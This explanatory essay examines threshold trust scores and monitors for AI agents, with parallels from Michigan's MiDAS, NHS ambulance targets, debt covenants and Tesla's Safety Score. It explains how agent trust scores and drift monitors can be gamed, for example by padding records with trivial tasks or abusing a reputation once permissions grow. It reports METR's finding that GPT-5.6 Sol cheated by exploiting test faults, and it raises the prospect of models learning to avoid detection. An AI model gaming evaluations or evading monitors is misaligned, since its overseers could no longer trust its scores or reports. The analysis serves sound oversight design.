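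### How an average hides a danger

AWS's weighted average can rate an agent "trusted" despite a zero for safety, and Microsoft's toolkit has the same weakness. In the toolkit's tutorial, security counts for 25 per cent of the score. If the total is a simple weighted sum, an agent with zero for security and full marks on the other four dimensions would score 750 out of 1000, which is within the "trusted" tier of 700 to 899.

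Neither the tutorial nor Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification with the same weights, writes out the sum. The specification requires the weights to add up to 1, which fits a weighted average. The calibration guide prints a plain weighted sum with four dimensions and different weights, and an agent with zero for behaviour and full marks elsewhere also scores 750 under it. The Rust code ignores the weights and takes a simple average, so an agent with zero for security would score 800. The agent is "trusted" in all of these versions. An earlier draft specification, Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), uses 750 as its example of a trusted score, and by default lets agents with 700 or more communicate fully with others.

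The score also falls slowly, because each new signal counts for only a tenth of its dimension. If an agent with a perfect record oversteps a security boundary once, its security mark falls from 100 to 90 and its total from 1000 to 975. It would leave the top tier only after five violations in a row, with a score of 898. As long as its other marks stay perfect, further security violations can never bring the total below 750.

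The toolkit also has a separate monitor that quarantines an agent, whatever its score, after ten refused requests for permissions it does not hold or if it makes more than 100 calls in a minute. The calibration guide recommends immediate suspension after a detected anomaly. But the quarantine ends after 15 minutes, and the monitor then resets its count of refused requests to zero. An agent with a "trusted" score returns to work with that score's permissions unless the application has also reported the quarantine to the scoring engine. The tutorial shows how to do this, but the developer has to add it.

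Changing the weights cannot solve the problem for every dimension. A zero in one dimension brings an otherwise perfect agent below 700 only if that dimension has a weight of more than 30 per cent, and at most three dimensions can have that much. A separate floor for safety, as in AWS's design, works whatever the weights. But each floor is another check that can go wrong. If a company sets five independent floors and each wrongly catches 1 per cent of safe agents, about 5 per cent of safe agents will fall below at least one.

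### Drift is not the same as harm

The usefulness of a drift score depends on what counts as normal variation. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a drift monitor for AI agents at banks. The monitor converts the reasoning an agent writes before each action into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. It averages the lists from a set of approved examples to form a baseline, then averages the lists from the agent's latest 100 actions. The drift score depends on the angle between the two averages and is zero when they point in the same direction.

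The monitor needs a threshold that random variation will seldom exceed. One common method splits the approved examples into two halves and measures how far apart the halves are by chance. For agents in the top tier, which here means those that could do the most damage, the baseline has 500 examples, so the method compares two averages of 250. In use, however, the monitor compares an average of 500 with an average of 100, and an average of 100 is much noisier. The variance of the difference is proportional to

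1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 in calibration

1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in use

The normal variation in use is therefore 50 per cent larger than the method assumes. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of normal top-tier agents flagged about 90 per cent of them.

The same mistake had the opposite effect in the lowest tier, where the baseline has only 50 examples. Two halves of 25 examples each vary more than the averages the monitor compares, so the threshold was 0.126 when it should have been about 0.052. One agent whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately altered received only the milder of two warnings.

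Narayanan and Nagaraj corrected the fault by calibrating with samples of the same sizes as in the real comparison, which were 500 and 100 for the top tier. They drew these samples at random from the approved examples 1,000 times to see how large drift scores get by chance. With the new thresholds, all ten normal agents passed, and the monitor gave the stronger warning for all seven altered agents, whose drift was between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold.

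The explanation of the fault is convincing because it follows from the sample sizes. The perfect result is weaker evidence because it comes from simulating only 17 agents, with one random seed and large alterations. Even at the researchers' target false-alarm rates, ten normal agents would all pass about 55 per cent of the time.

Even a well-calibrated drift score shows only that something has changed. Narayanan and Nagaraj call a score above the threshold "necessary but not sufficient" for action, and their milder warning sends the case to a human reviewer. But if nobody resolves the warning within two days, the software automatically quarantines a top-tier agent, so a false alarm that nobody reviews leads to a demotion.

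Harmless changes in behaviour are common, and they can set off alerts. An agent that handles refunds will drift when its company launches a product and customers start asking about it. The method in Microsoft's 2026 specification compares the mix of actions in an agent's last hour with the mix over the previous month, and raises an alert if a measure of the difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, exceeds 0.5. If one of an agent's last 20 actions uses a tool that is absent from its baseline, the divergence is about 0.95, whether the agent used the tool well or badly. The method needs only five recent actions, so chance can also trigger an alert. Suppose half of an agent's actions are file reads and half are database queries. Five actions chosen at random will all be of one kind about 6 per cent of the time, and the method will then raise an alert even though the agent has not changed.

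Harm can also occur without drift. If an agent was already approving fraudulent refunds when its operator recorded the baseline, it can keep doing so without raising its drift score. A single harmful action is also hard to detect, because it makes up only one hundredth of the average that Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor uses. The monitor's only input is what an agent writes about its reasoning, which does not always match how the model reached its decision.

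Drift can still reveal problems that other measures miss. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's example, an agent keeps approving 73 per cent of credit applications but starts doing so for different reasons, which someone could exploit. A monitor that tracked only the approval rate would miss this change.

### When one failure stops other agents

Narayanan and Nagaraj also simulated what happens when agents rely on each other's output. They made one agent, which coordinated trades, fail its safety test. Their rule then blocked every agent that used that agent's output, directly or through other agents. Six agents lost permission to run although all six had passed their own tests.

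The rule makes sense if the first agent's failure is real, because the other six agents may be working with corrupted data. The simulation cannot show whether those six were unsafe, since the researchers had deliberately altered their reasoning. If the original failure is a false alarm, the rule stops seven safe agents because of one mistake.

Agents at the end of a chain are the most exposed to false alarms. One of the blocked agents only formats reports, but it depends on six others. If each agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly failing a round of tests, the formatter will be stopped in about 7 per cent of rounds, and in most of those rounds it will have passed its own test.

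### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to accuse people of fraud. MiDAS compared what people had said in their benefit claims with what their employers had reported. A mismatch was enough to start the process, and the consequences followed automatically, as they do with a trigger, although MiDAS did not calculate a behaviour score like those above.

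Some mismatches came from averaging. Employers reported wages for each quarter, and MiDAS could spread the total evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $10,400 in the first eight weeks of a quarter and then lost her job. She would appear to have earned $800 every week, including the five for which she had truthfully reported no income.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described what happened next, as alleged by the people who sued. MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that she no longer had any reason to check. If she did not reply within ten days, or if she gave certain answers, the system issued a fraud finding, and no employee had to look at the case. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and could take it from her wages and tax refunds.

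The agency first reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement, and about 93 per cent were wrong. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article by Robert Charette in *IEEE Spectrum*, gives the results of a wider review. Of 40,195 automatic findings, 85 per cent were wrong, as were 44 per cent of another 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. Together that makes about 44,000 wrong findings. Some people received more than one, and most accounts put the number of people falsely accused at around 40,000.

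The lower error rate in the cases that staff handled does not prove that staff prevented errors, because those cases may have differed from the automatic ones. The error rates are also shares of accusations, like the shares of flagged agents in the first example, so they do not show what share of honest claimants MiDAS accused. If 1 per cent of claimants had committed fraud and MiDAS had caught them all, wrongly accusing just 5.7 per cent of honest claimants would have made 85 per cent of its findings wrong. A low rate of fraud could therefore explain much of the error rate, but the averaged wages and the treatment of silence as guilt suggest that bad rules contributed too.

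The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in 2015. By 2017 it had refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

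## Gaming the cut-off

A threshold also gives people a reason to influence scores, and that reason is strongest just below the line. Suppose an agent needs a score of 70 to get write access. Raising its score from 69 to 70 gets it that access, while raising it from 40 to 41 or from 85 to 86 makes no difference to its access.

Suppose write access is worth $10,000 to the builder and each extra point costs $2,000. At 69, one point below the cut-off, the builder can pay $2,000 for something worth $10,000. If the operator instead released the same value gradually, with each point between 60 and 80 adding $500, nobody would pay $2,000 for a point.

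A gradual reward does not always remove the incentive to manipulate a score, though. Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart’s Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, model a lender that sets each borrower's interest rate from a credit score, with no cut-off. Every borrower gains from a slightly higher score, and the weakest borrowers gain most because the same rise lowers their rate by more. In one version of the model, the cost of manipulation grows with the square of its size, so very small changes cost almost nothing and every borrower manipulates at least a little. A cut-off, by contrast, gives a few parties a strong incentive to manipulate their scores and most parties none.

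### Who crosses the line

Computer scientists study this behaviour under the name strategic classification. The founding paper, *Strategic Classification* (2015) by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. The Contestant reads the rule and can then change the features it uses, which takes effort or money. The Jury wants to accept only those who deserved it before they changed anything, while the Contestant wants to be accepted.

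A party moves if the permission is worth more to it than the move costs. If the permission is worth v and each point costs k, the furthest a party will climb is

reach = v / k

With a value of 10 and a cost of 2 per point, the reach is 5 points. If the threshold is 70, every party with a score of 65 or more ends up across it. (A party at exactly 65 breaks even, and the example counts it as moving.) An operator who knows this can raise the threshold to 75:

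| Original score | Threshold at 70 | Threshold at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65 | Stays out | Stays out |
| 65–69 | Pays 2 to 10 and gets in | Stays out |
| 70–74 | Gets in free | Pays 2 to 10 and gets in |
| 75 and above | Gets in free | Gets in free |

The higher threshold admits exactly the agents the operator wanted to admit, those that originally scored 70 or more. But the honest agents that scored between 70 and 74 now have to pay to raise scores that already showed they qualified. If there are ten agents at each whole-number score, these fifty agents pay 300 in total, and this makes no agent safer.

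The example also shows how gaming appears in data. With the threshold at 70, the fifty agents that started between 65 and 69 all move to exactly 70, since going further would take more effort and gain nothing. Sixty agents then score 70 and none score 65 to 69. This excess just on the favourable side of a threshold is called bunching. Real data usually show a dip below the threshold rather than an empty gap, because some parties find gaming harder than others or refuse to do it.

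Those differences also weaken the case for raising the threshold. Suppose half the builders will not game the score. At a threshold of 70, 25 agents that should have stayed out get in. A threshold of 75 keeps them out, but it also excludes 25 agents that deserved the permission and whose builders would not inflate their scores. The operator has replaced 25 misses with 25 false alarms, and the only agents from the 70–74 range that get in are those whose builders were willing to game.

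Gamba and Hennesy reach a related result for credit scores. If every borrower inflates its figures by the same amount, the lender can subtract that amount and predict defaults as well as if nobody had manipulated anything. In some cases, their lender does best by making the score more sensitive, so that everyone has a reason to inflate. This works only if manipulation is close to universal.

Choosing the best rule is much harder when it uses several features and the effort needed to change them can follow any pattern. *Strategic Classification* proves that finding a rule close to the best one is then NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large case. This is true even if the Jury already knows the right answer for every member of the population. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) considers a more modest goal, a rule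 that no small adjustment would improve, and shows that no fast method can always find one under a standard assumption. Both results concern the worst cases, so an operator with a simple score may still find a good rule. But there is unlikely to be a general formula for correcting a multi-part score like AWS's for gaming.

### Gaming and real improvement

In Hardt's model, a party that raises its score from 66 to 70 is no safer than before. Later papers, including *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), relax this assumption. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), which studies promotion and relegation between levels, distinguishes gaming, which changes only the feature that the rule observes, from improvement, which also changes the true attribute.

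A party that only wants the permission will raise its score by whichever method takes less effort. Suppose the permission is worth 10 units of effort to each builder, and a builder can gain a point through better safety testing for 3 units or through cosmetic changes to the agent's logs for 2. Builders up to 5 points below the threshold will then make cosmetic changes. If the operator starts to inspect the logs, and this raises the effort of cosmetic changes to 4 units per point, testing becomes the easier option. Builders up to 3.3 points below the threshold will then make their agents safer, and the rest will do nothing.

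According to earlier work described in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, a rule can encourage improvement only if some way to improve is more cost-efficient than every way to game. This condition is demanding because a single easy way to game that the operator overlooks is enough to break it. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) adds that the problem becomes much harder in the more realistic situation where no such way to improve exists.

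A good rule can be easier to find when parties improve rather than game. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) gives an example in which a learner can find a rule with no errors if parties improve, but cannot avoid a large error if they game. It also proves that this advantage is not general, because a property that makes a problem learnable when parties game does not guarantee that the problem is learnable when they improve.

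### Debt covenants

Loans to companies often contain financial covenants, which are promises to keep an accounting figure on the right side of a limit, such as net worth above $1 billion. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, explain that control rights pass to the lender as soon as the figure falls below the limit, however slightly. The lender can then use the threat of demanding early repayment to raise the interest rate, reduce the available credit or intervene in the company's investments.

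Breaching a loan covenant works much like a demotion because the company loses freedom when an accounting figure crosses a threshold, although such a figure is not quite a behaviour score. The lender gains rights automatically but decides how to use them. Lenders rarely demand immediate repayment.

Companies still have good reason to avoid a breach. Chava and Roberts studied American companies that had covenants on net worth or on the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts) between 1994 and 2005. After a breach, a company's quarterly investment fell by about 1 per cent of its capital, which was a 13 per cent drop from its earlier level. The fall was 1.7 per cent of capital for companies with no earlier dealings with their lender, but 0.2 per cent for those with a long-standing lender. In the model, this means that the value of staying inside the limit differs between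 companies, so their reach does too.

Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, looked for bunching in Dealscan, a database of private loans to companies. They measured the slack in each loan, the distance between the company's figure and its limit, and counted the cases at each distance. Unusually many cases fell just inside the limit and unusually few just outside, whereas the counts should change smoothly across it if companies made no effort to avoid a breach. Lenders set the limits tightly and used them as "trip wires", so many companies were close enough to have a reason to act.

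Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the analysis and got similar results, both for the original period and for 2000–2019. But the results depended on the width of the bands used for counting. Suppose there are 100 companies in each 1 per cent band around the limit, and 20 move from just outside it to just inside. With 1 per cent bands, the counts are 120 inside and 80 outside, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With 10 per cent bands, they are 1,020 and 980, which could easily be chance.

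They also found no support for bunching in the most common financial covenant, which limits debt as a multiple of EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of operating profit). They suggest that companies' incentive and ability to avoid a breach vary between covenants. Poor measurement might also explain the result. Chava and Roberts left this covenant out of their study because "debt" can mean total debt, long-term debt or secured debt, depending on the contract. A researcher who used the wrong definition would miscalculate how far companies are from their limits, making any bunching harder to detect.

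### Star ratings and the eight-minute ambulance

Between 2001 and 2005, the National Health Service in England rated each of its trusts (the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services) from zero to three stars. Trusts with three stars became eligible for "earned autonomy", while the chief executive of a trust with none risked losing the job (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*).

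Ambulance trusts met their target if they responded to at least 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, so there was one threshold for each response and another for the trust as a whole. An ambulance that took eight and a half minutes counted the same as one that took half an hour.

The target dated from 1996 but had little effect at first. Of 17 trusts with comparable records, only one was above 75 per cent in the year to March 2000, and two were below 40 per cent. The target began to count towards ambulance trusts' star ratings at the end of 2002. In the year to March 2005, 14 of the 17 exceeded it and the worst achieved 71 per cent. Wales had the same target but no star ratings, and its rate stayed at about 50 per cent from 2001 to 2004. The comparison suggests that trusts responded to the consequences of missing the target, since neither country had improved much under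 the target alone.

Some ambulance trusts responded to the eight-minute cut-off by changing their records. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) uses evidence from the Commission for Health Improvement, the health inspectorate at the time. In a trust with honest records, the number of responses falls gradually as response time increases. Other trusts had a spike at eight minutes and a sudden drop after it, which strongly implies that someone had reclassified times between eight and nine minutes. The inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance trusts.

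A trust could also raise its success rate without altering any times. The share of emergency calls that trusts logged as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, so they cannot all have used the same definition. Suppose a trust reaches 70 of 100 life-threatening calls in time. If it moves ten of the late calls into a less urgent category, its rate rises to 70 out of 90, or 78 per cent, and it meets the target. The rules were also ambiguous about when the clock started.

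Other responses are harder to classify because they can produce a real improvement in what the target measures while harming other patients. Bevan and Hood report strong allegations that some trusts moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns. That would bring ambulances to more patients within eight minutes, but rural patients would wait longer. In Bristol, an eye service met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. New patients were seen sooner, but at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years because of the cancellations and delays.

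Trusts also earned stars for a narrow set of achievements. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult critical care. A three-star trust could earn more autonomy while one of its services was dangerously poor.

### Tesla's Safety Score

In September 2021, Tesla began letting more drivers request an early version of Full Self-Driving, driver-assistance software that, despite its name, requires the driver to stay alert with hands on the wheel. Tesla told applicants that it was using their driving data and Safety Score to decide who was eligible, in a message reproduced in Jalopnik's *Tesla Is Now Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'*.

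*Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving* lists the five things the car recorded: forward collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, and forced shutdowns of the self-driving features when the driver was inattentive. Drivers had to keep a high score for a week. Tesla planned to start with drivers who had a perfect score of 100, according to CleanTechnica (2021), a news site that covers electric cars. A single hard stop could put a driver below that threshold.

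One driver who was aiming for 100 describes the effect in CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Safety Score Algorithm Is Extremely Sensitive*. The driver became even more cautious than usual, but stopping quickly for a badly timed yellow light lowered that day's score to 97. Teslarati reported a similar complaint from another owner.

Some drivers concluded that they should avoid braking to protect their scores. Vice described one who decided it was better not to brake for a cyclist. CleanTechnica's *I’d Bet Tesla’s “Safety Score” Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021) repeats a second-hand story about someone who ran a stop sign to avoid braking. InsideEVs described a driver who filmed a trip to find out what affected his score. He could speed, ignore red lights and leave his turn signals off without losing points, but he lost points for braking, turning and following other cars.

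These are anecdotes, and some of the stories told at the time were jokes. They do not show how many people drove more dangerously, and CleanTechnica's writer believed the score had made driving safer overall. That may be right, because the easiest way to avoid hard braking is usually to leave more space in front and look further ahead. But the score rewarded drivers equally for not needing to brake hard and for failing to brake when necessary.

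Tesla has since changed the formula. Cars with newer computers no longer count braking while they detect a yellow light, according to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*. Tesla's *Safety Score* now lists excessive speeding as a factor, so one of the filmed driver's tricks would lower the score. It also lists driving between 11 pm and 4 am, so a nurse who works nights can lose points however carefully she drives.

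### Others who can move a score

Tesla's revisions to its scoring formula changed drivers' scores even when their driving stayed the same. Whoever adjusts a formula can therefore move people across a threshold, and so can whoever keeps the records. Ambulance trusts, for example, supplied the data that determined their own ratings.

The people who set a cut-off can move it instead of the score. Luneva (2025), in *Explaining Debt Covenant Amendments*, studies how often lenders and companies change covenants after signing a loan. In her model, amendments are frequent because contracts leave a lot out, the parties later learn a great deal that the contract could not take into account, and amendments cost little compared with their benefits. So a changed limit is often a sensible correction. But if a lender loosens the limit for a company that is about to breach it, data that use the new limit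 never show that company just outside it. Some of the bunching around covenant limits could arise this way, without anyone manipulating the accounts.

Those in charge may also prefer not to check for gaming. Bevan and Hood point out that the government claimed credit for the improvements but did not systematically audit the data behind the star ratings. They compare this to Admiral Nelson putting a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal. They add that Soviet supervisors had an interest in the same production figures as the factories and often went along with the gaming.

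For AI systems, a choice about how to record cheating can have a larger effect than any of these. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, published a measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains the method. METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and from the results it estimates the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same standard software. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task does not allow. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

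| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same tests. If a company let models work unsupervised once their time horizon passed 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would qualify under two of the three counting rules. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Other evidence led it to believe that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, which makes the highest figure implausible.

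METR also thinks that a model's instructions and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often it cheats, so whoever writes the test also influences the score. OpenAI, the party under test, had some control over publication because its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on this evaluation as formal oversight.

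### When bunching reflects honest effort

Bunching alone does not prove gaming. An ambulance trust may hire more crews until most of its responses take less than eight minutes, and a company close to its covenant limit may cut waste. Both can end up just within the limit through real improvement, which the rule was meant to encourage. Bevan and Hood make the more general point that when a trust reports that it has met its targets, the reported figure is the same whether all is well, the trust has neglected whatever had no target, it has met the letter of the target but defeated its purpose, or it has missed the target and hidden the failure.

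The shape of the bunching offers a clue to whether the recorded times are accurate. More crews would shorten journeys by varying amounts, which would shift the whole distribution of response times rather than leave a spike at exactly eight minutes. But a sharp spike is weaker evidence of false records when staff can control the result precisely. Waiting times in English emergency departments also peaked at their four-hour limit, though less sharply than ambulance times did at eight minutes. A doctor who notices that a patient has waited three hours and fifty minutes can really see that patient next, perhaps at the expense of someone sicker.

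An independent record of the same events is better evidence. In 2002/03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90 per cent of their emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in a survey reported waiting less than that. Two years later the official figure was 96 per cent, and 77 per cent of surveyed patients reported waiting less than four hours. The 8-point rise in the survey suggests that waits did get shorter. The survey figure was still 19 points below the official one, though patients may have misremembered or started counting earlier than the hospital did.

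Auditors can also check the original records. Checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors in at least one waiting-time measure at 19 of them, and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. A later report, covering 55 trusts, concluded that the errors did not undermine the national trends. Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care. This evidence suggests that services improved while a minority of trusts manipulated their figures. Such figures may be good enough for judging a national policy, but not for deciding which trust should get more autonomy, because a reliable national average can include individual trusts whose figures are false.

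*Earnings Management to Avoid Debt Covenant Violations and Future Performance* compares companies that broke a debt covenant with others that had a similar risk of doing so but did not, and follows their later accounts and share prices. Breaches were costly for shareholders, but there was only limited evidence of significant costs from adjusting accruals, the accounting entries for income and expenses not yet matched by cash. The adjustments could still do harm, because a lender that relied on the accounts may have lost its chance to step in.

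The same approach works for agents, provided there are enough of them. In the worked example with a threshold of 70, sixty agents score exactly 70 after the rule is introduced, fifty of whom have moved up from below. Suppose that before the rule, an agent at 70 had a 10 per cent chance of causing an incident within a year, and each point lower added one percentage point. If the fifty newcomers have really improved, about 10 per cent of the group should cause an incident. If they have only gamed the score, the figure should be 12.5 per cent. Among sixty agents, that is a difference between 6 and 7.5 incidents, which could easily be due to chance. If the group had 6,000 agents, the difference would be between 600 and 750 incidents, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

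A drop in detected cases is also ambiguous, because gaming may have become rarer or harder to see. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models showed far less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

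## Building a good record cheaply and misusing it later

A party can reach a high score with every entry in its log correct and still do harm once it has the permission. Unlike an ambulance trust that records a nine-minute response as eight minutes, this party has an accurate record. The mistake is using that record to predict conduct under different conditions. The earlier work may have been much easier or less risky than the work the permission allows, or the party may have behaved well only while it had little to gain from behaving badly.

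### From reading to writing

The read-only probation in AWS's design is a clear case, because the record that earns an agent write access contains no writes.

Suppose half of a company's new agents damage data in 1 of every 1,000 writes and the other half in 1 of every 20, and all of them read equally well. The operator wants to know whether a particular agent belongs to the careless half. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

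odds after the record = odds before × (chance of this record from a careless agent / chance of it from a careful one)

Careful and careless agents are equally likely to complete 50 clean reads, so the ratio is 1 and the chance that this agent is careless stays at 50 per cent. Five thousand clean reads would not change it. After 50 clean writes, the ratio would be 0.95⁵⁰ / 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.08, and the chance would fall to 7.5 per cent.

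An agent's record on real read tasks usually gives some evidence of how it will handle writes. An agent that confuses two customers' accounts when it looks them up will probably also confuse them when it changes one. Other dangers may not show up in the record at all. An agent that would obey a malicious instruction to delete files can come across such instructions every day on probation and do no damage, because it has no tool to delete anything.

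In addition to the record, AWS requires every change to an agent's instructions, configuration or tools to pass a set of tests before release. The tests include planted instructions and requests to leak data, and a single unauthorised tool call in any test blocks the release. The first promotion is also fairly small, because a person still approves high-risk actions in the next tier.

The larger step is into the "trusted" tier, where only anomalies go to review. By then the record includes writes, but a reviewer has stopped the worst of them, so the results reflect both the agent and its reviewer. The proposals the reviewer rejected are better evidence of what the agent would do alone.

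### Choosing easy tasks

Some agents, or the people who run them, can choose which tasks to accept. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework for handing tasks to AI agents and people, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. One way to store that history is a ledger that nobody can alter, with an entry for every completed task, but this would not stop an agent from accepting only easy tasks.

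Suppose two agents are competing for a permission that requires a success rate of 95 per cent:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on easy tasks | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Success rate on hard tasks | 80% | 90% |
| Share of accepted tasks that are hard | None | 80% |
| Recorded success rate | 99.5% | 92% |

Agent B is better at both kinds of task, but only Agent A gets the permission. If the permission is for hard tasks, Agent A will fail at one in five of them. A tamper-proof ledger does not prevent this, because both records are true.

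Tomašev and colleagues limit the damage by restricting the permissions a score can earn. An agent with a reputation score above a threshold can get standing permissions for routine tasks that do little harm and are easy to reverse. In fields such as health care or critical infrastructure, an agent gets access for one task at a time, with a person's approval where appropriate. They also suggest separate credentials for particular skills instead of a single score.

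Easy tasks are especially valuable in Microsoft's toolkit, because each completed task counts as full marks for policy compliance as well as for output quality, even if no policy was relevant to it. Under the weights in the tutorial, these two dimensions make up 45 per cent of the score. If the total is a plain weighted sum and the other three dimensions stay at a starting value of 50, a new agent's score after n completed tasks is

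725 − 225 × 0.9ⁿ

A sample policy in the tutorial denies write operations to agents scoring below 700. An agent starts at 500 and passes 700 after 21 completed tasks, which would lift the block. The tasks can be trivial, because the tutorial's sample code records every successful tool call, including reading a file, as a completed task. If completed tasks counted only towards quality, they could never raise the score above 600, and the agent would need other evidence before it could write.

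### When it pays to spend a reputation

Some parties could do the harder work safely but would gain more by abusing the permission. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a service provider, such as an AI agent and whoever controls it, that chooses in each period between honest work and a one-off theft. The provider's reputation has a level, which is how well customers rate it, and a maturity, which is how much evidence supports that rating. Both range from 0 to 1.

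Customers entrust more business to a provider when its level and maturity are both high. In the paper's numerical examples, the volume of business is the square root of level × maturity. A provider with a level of 0.9 therefore gets three times as much business with a maturity of 0.9 as with a maturity of 0.1.

An honest provider earns a fee on this volume in every period. A dishonest one takes a large share of the volume once, pays to start again, and continues with a poor reputation. In the simplest version of the model, only a theft changes a provider's reputation. The two choices are then worth

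honesty: f × v / (1 − β)

theft: θ × v − K + β × f × r / (1 − β)

Here v is the volume of business now, f is the fee as a share of that volume, θ is the share the provider could steal, K is the cost of starting again, and r is the volume it would have afterwards. The discount factor β is the value today of a dollar due in the next period, and dividing by 1 − β adds up all future income. The provider stays honest if the first amount is at least as large as the second. (The second formula assumes that it stays honest after restarting, which is its best choice in the examples below.)

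An agent might handle up to $10,000 a week of its customers' money. With the paper's baseline values, its owner earns a 6 per cent fee and could steal 70 per cent. The owner would pay $500 to start again and would then handle $100 a week.

| Weekly volume | β | Value of honesty | Value of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 0.90 | $1,800 | $1,654 |
| $10,000 | 0.90 | $6,000 | $6,554 |
| $10,000 | 0.95 | $12,000 | $6,614 |

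If β is 0.90, theft starts to pay at about $4,460 a week, so the owner stays honest at $3,000 but steals at $10,000. An operator who has watched this agent handle $3,000 a week honestly for a year has an accurate record, and the owner had no secret plan during that year. But if the operator rewards this record by raising the limit to $10,000, the higher limit makes theft worthwhile. A fixed ceiling of $4,000 would have kept the agent honest.

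A better reputation makes theft more tempting if θ is greater than f / (1 − β), and less tempting if θ is smaller. Suppose the owner could steal 70 cents of each dollar of volume. When β is 0.90, the future fees on that dollar are worth 60 cents, so theft becomes more attractive as the business grows. When β is 0.95, the fees are worth $1.20, so growth gives the owner more reason to stay honest. β could be 0.90 rather than 0.95 simply because the owner sees a one in ten chance each week that the business will end, rather than one in twenty.

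The simple formula often makes theft look less attractive than it would be, because it assumes the restarted agent stays at $100 a week forever. Even with β at 0.95, theft would pay if the agent could win back its full $10,000 a week within 15 weeks. The formula also leaves out the effort an honest provider must spend to keep its reputation.

Gatta and colleagues solve the full model by computer, letting reputations change over time. When reputations change slowly, the results closely match the simple formula. When they change faster, a better reputation can make theft more tempting for some providers and less tempting for others. The model has not yet been compared with data from real markets for AI agents. In the model, theft always damages the thief's reputation, but in practice some misconduct goes unnoticed, and the chance of escaping notice makes misconduct more attractive.

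### The price of a new name

Reputation does less to deter cheating when a party can drop its name and take another. Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed this problem for the early internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, and Gatta and colleagues build on their work. In Friedman and Resnick's model, strangers repeatedly meet in pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

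If names are permanent, the cheat's next partner can look up the cheating and cheat in return. The cheat gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round, getting −1 instead of 1. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as cheating if the player has at least a one-half chance of still being there for the next round. If players can change names freely, the cheat can avoid the 2-point loss by taking a new name, because the next partner sees only a newcomer.

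Communities can respond by treating all newcomers badly until they have earned better treatment. This protects cooperation because anyone who starts again under a new name is treated badly again, but it also penalises honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that if a few players are malicious, or if people sometimes make mistakes, no other stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation as long as people can change names freely.

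Probation for AI agents can serve the same purpose. Even if an agent's record of reading is poor evidence of how it will use write access, having to build that record makes a ruined identity harder to replace. How much harder depends on how long probation lasts. The promotion rule in AWS's design counts actions, not days, and software may need only minutes for a hundred reads. An owner whose agent had lost its write access could then start again with a new one with almost no delay, unless the operator recognised the owner.

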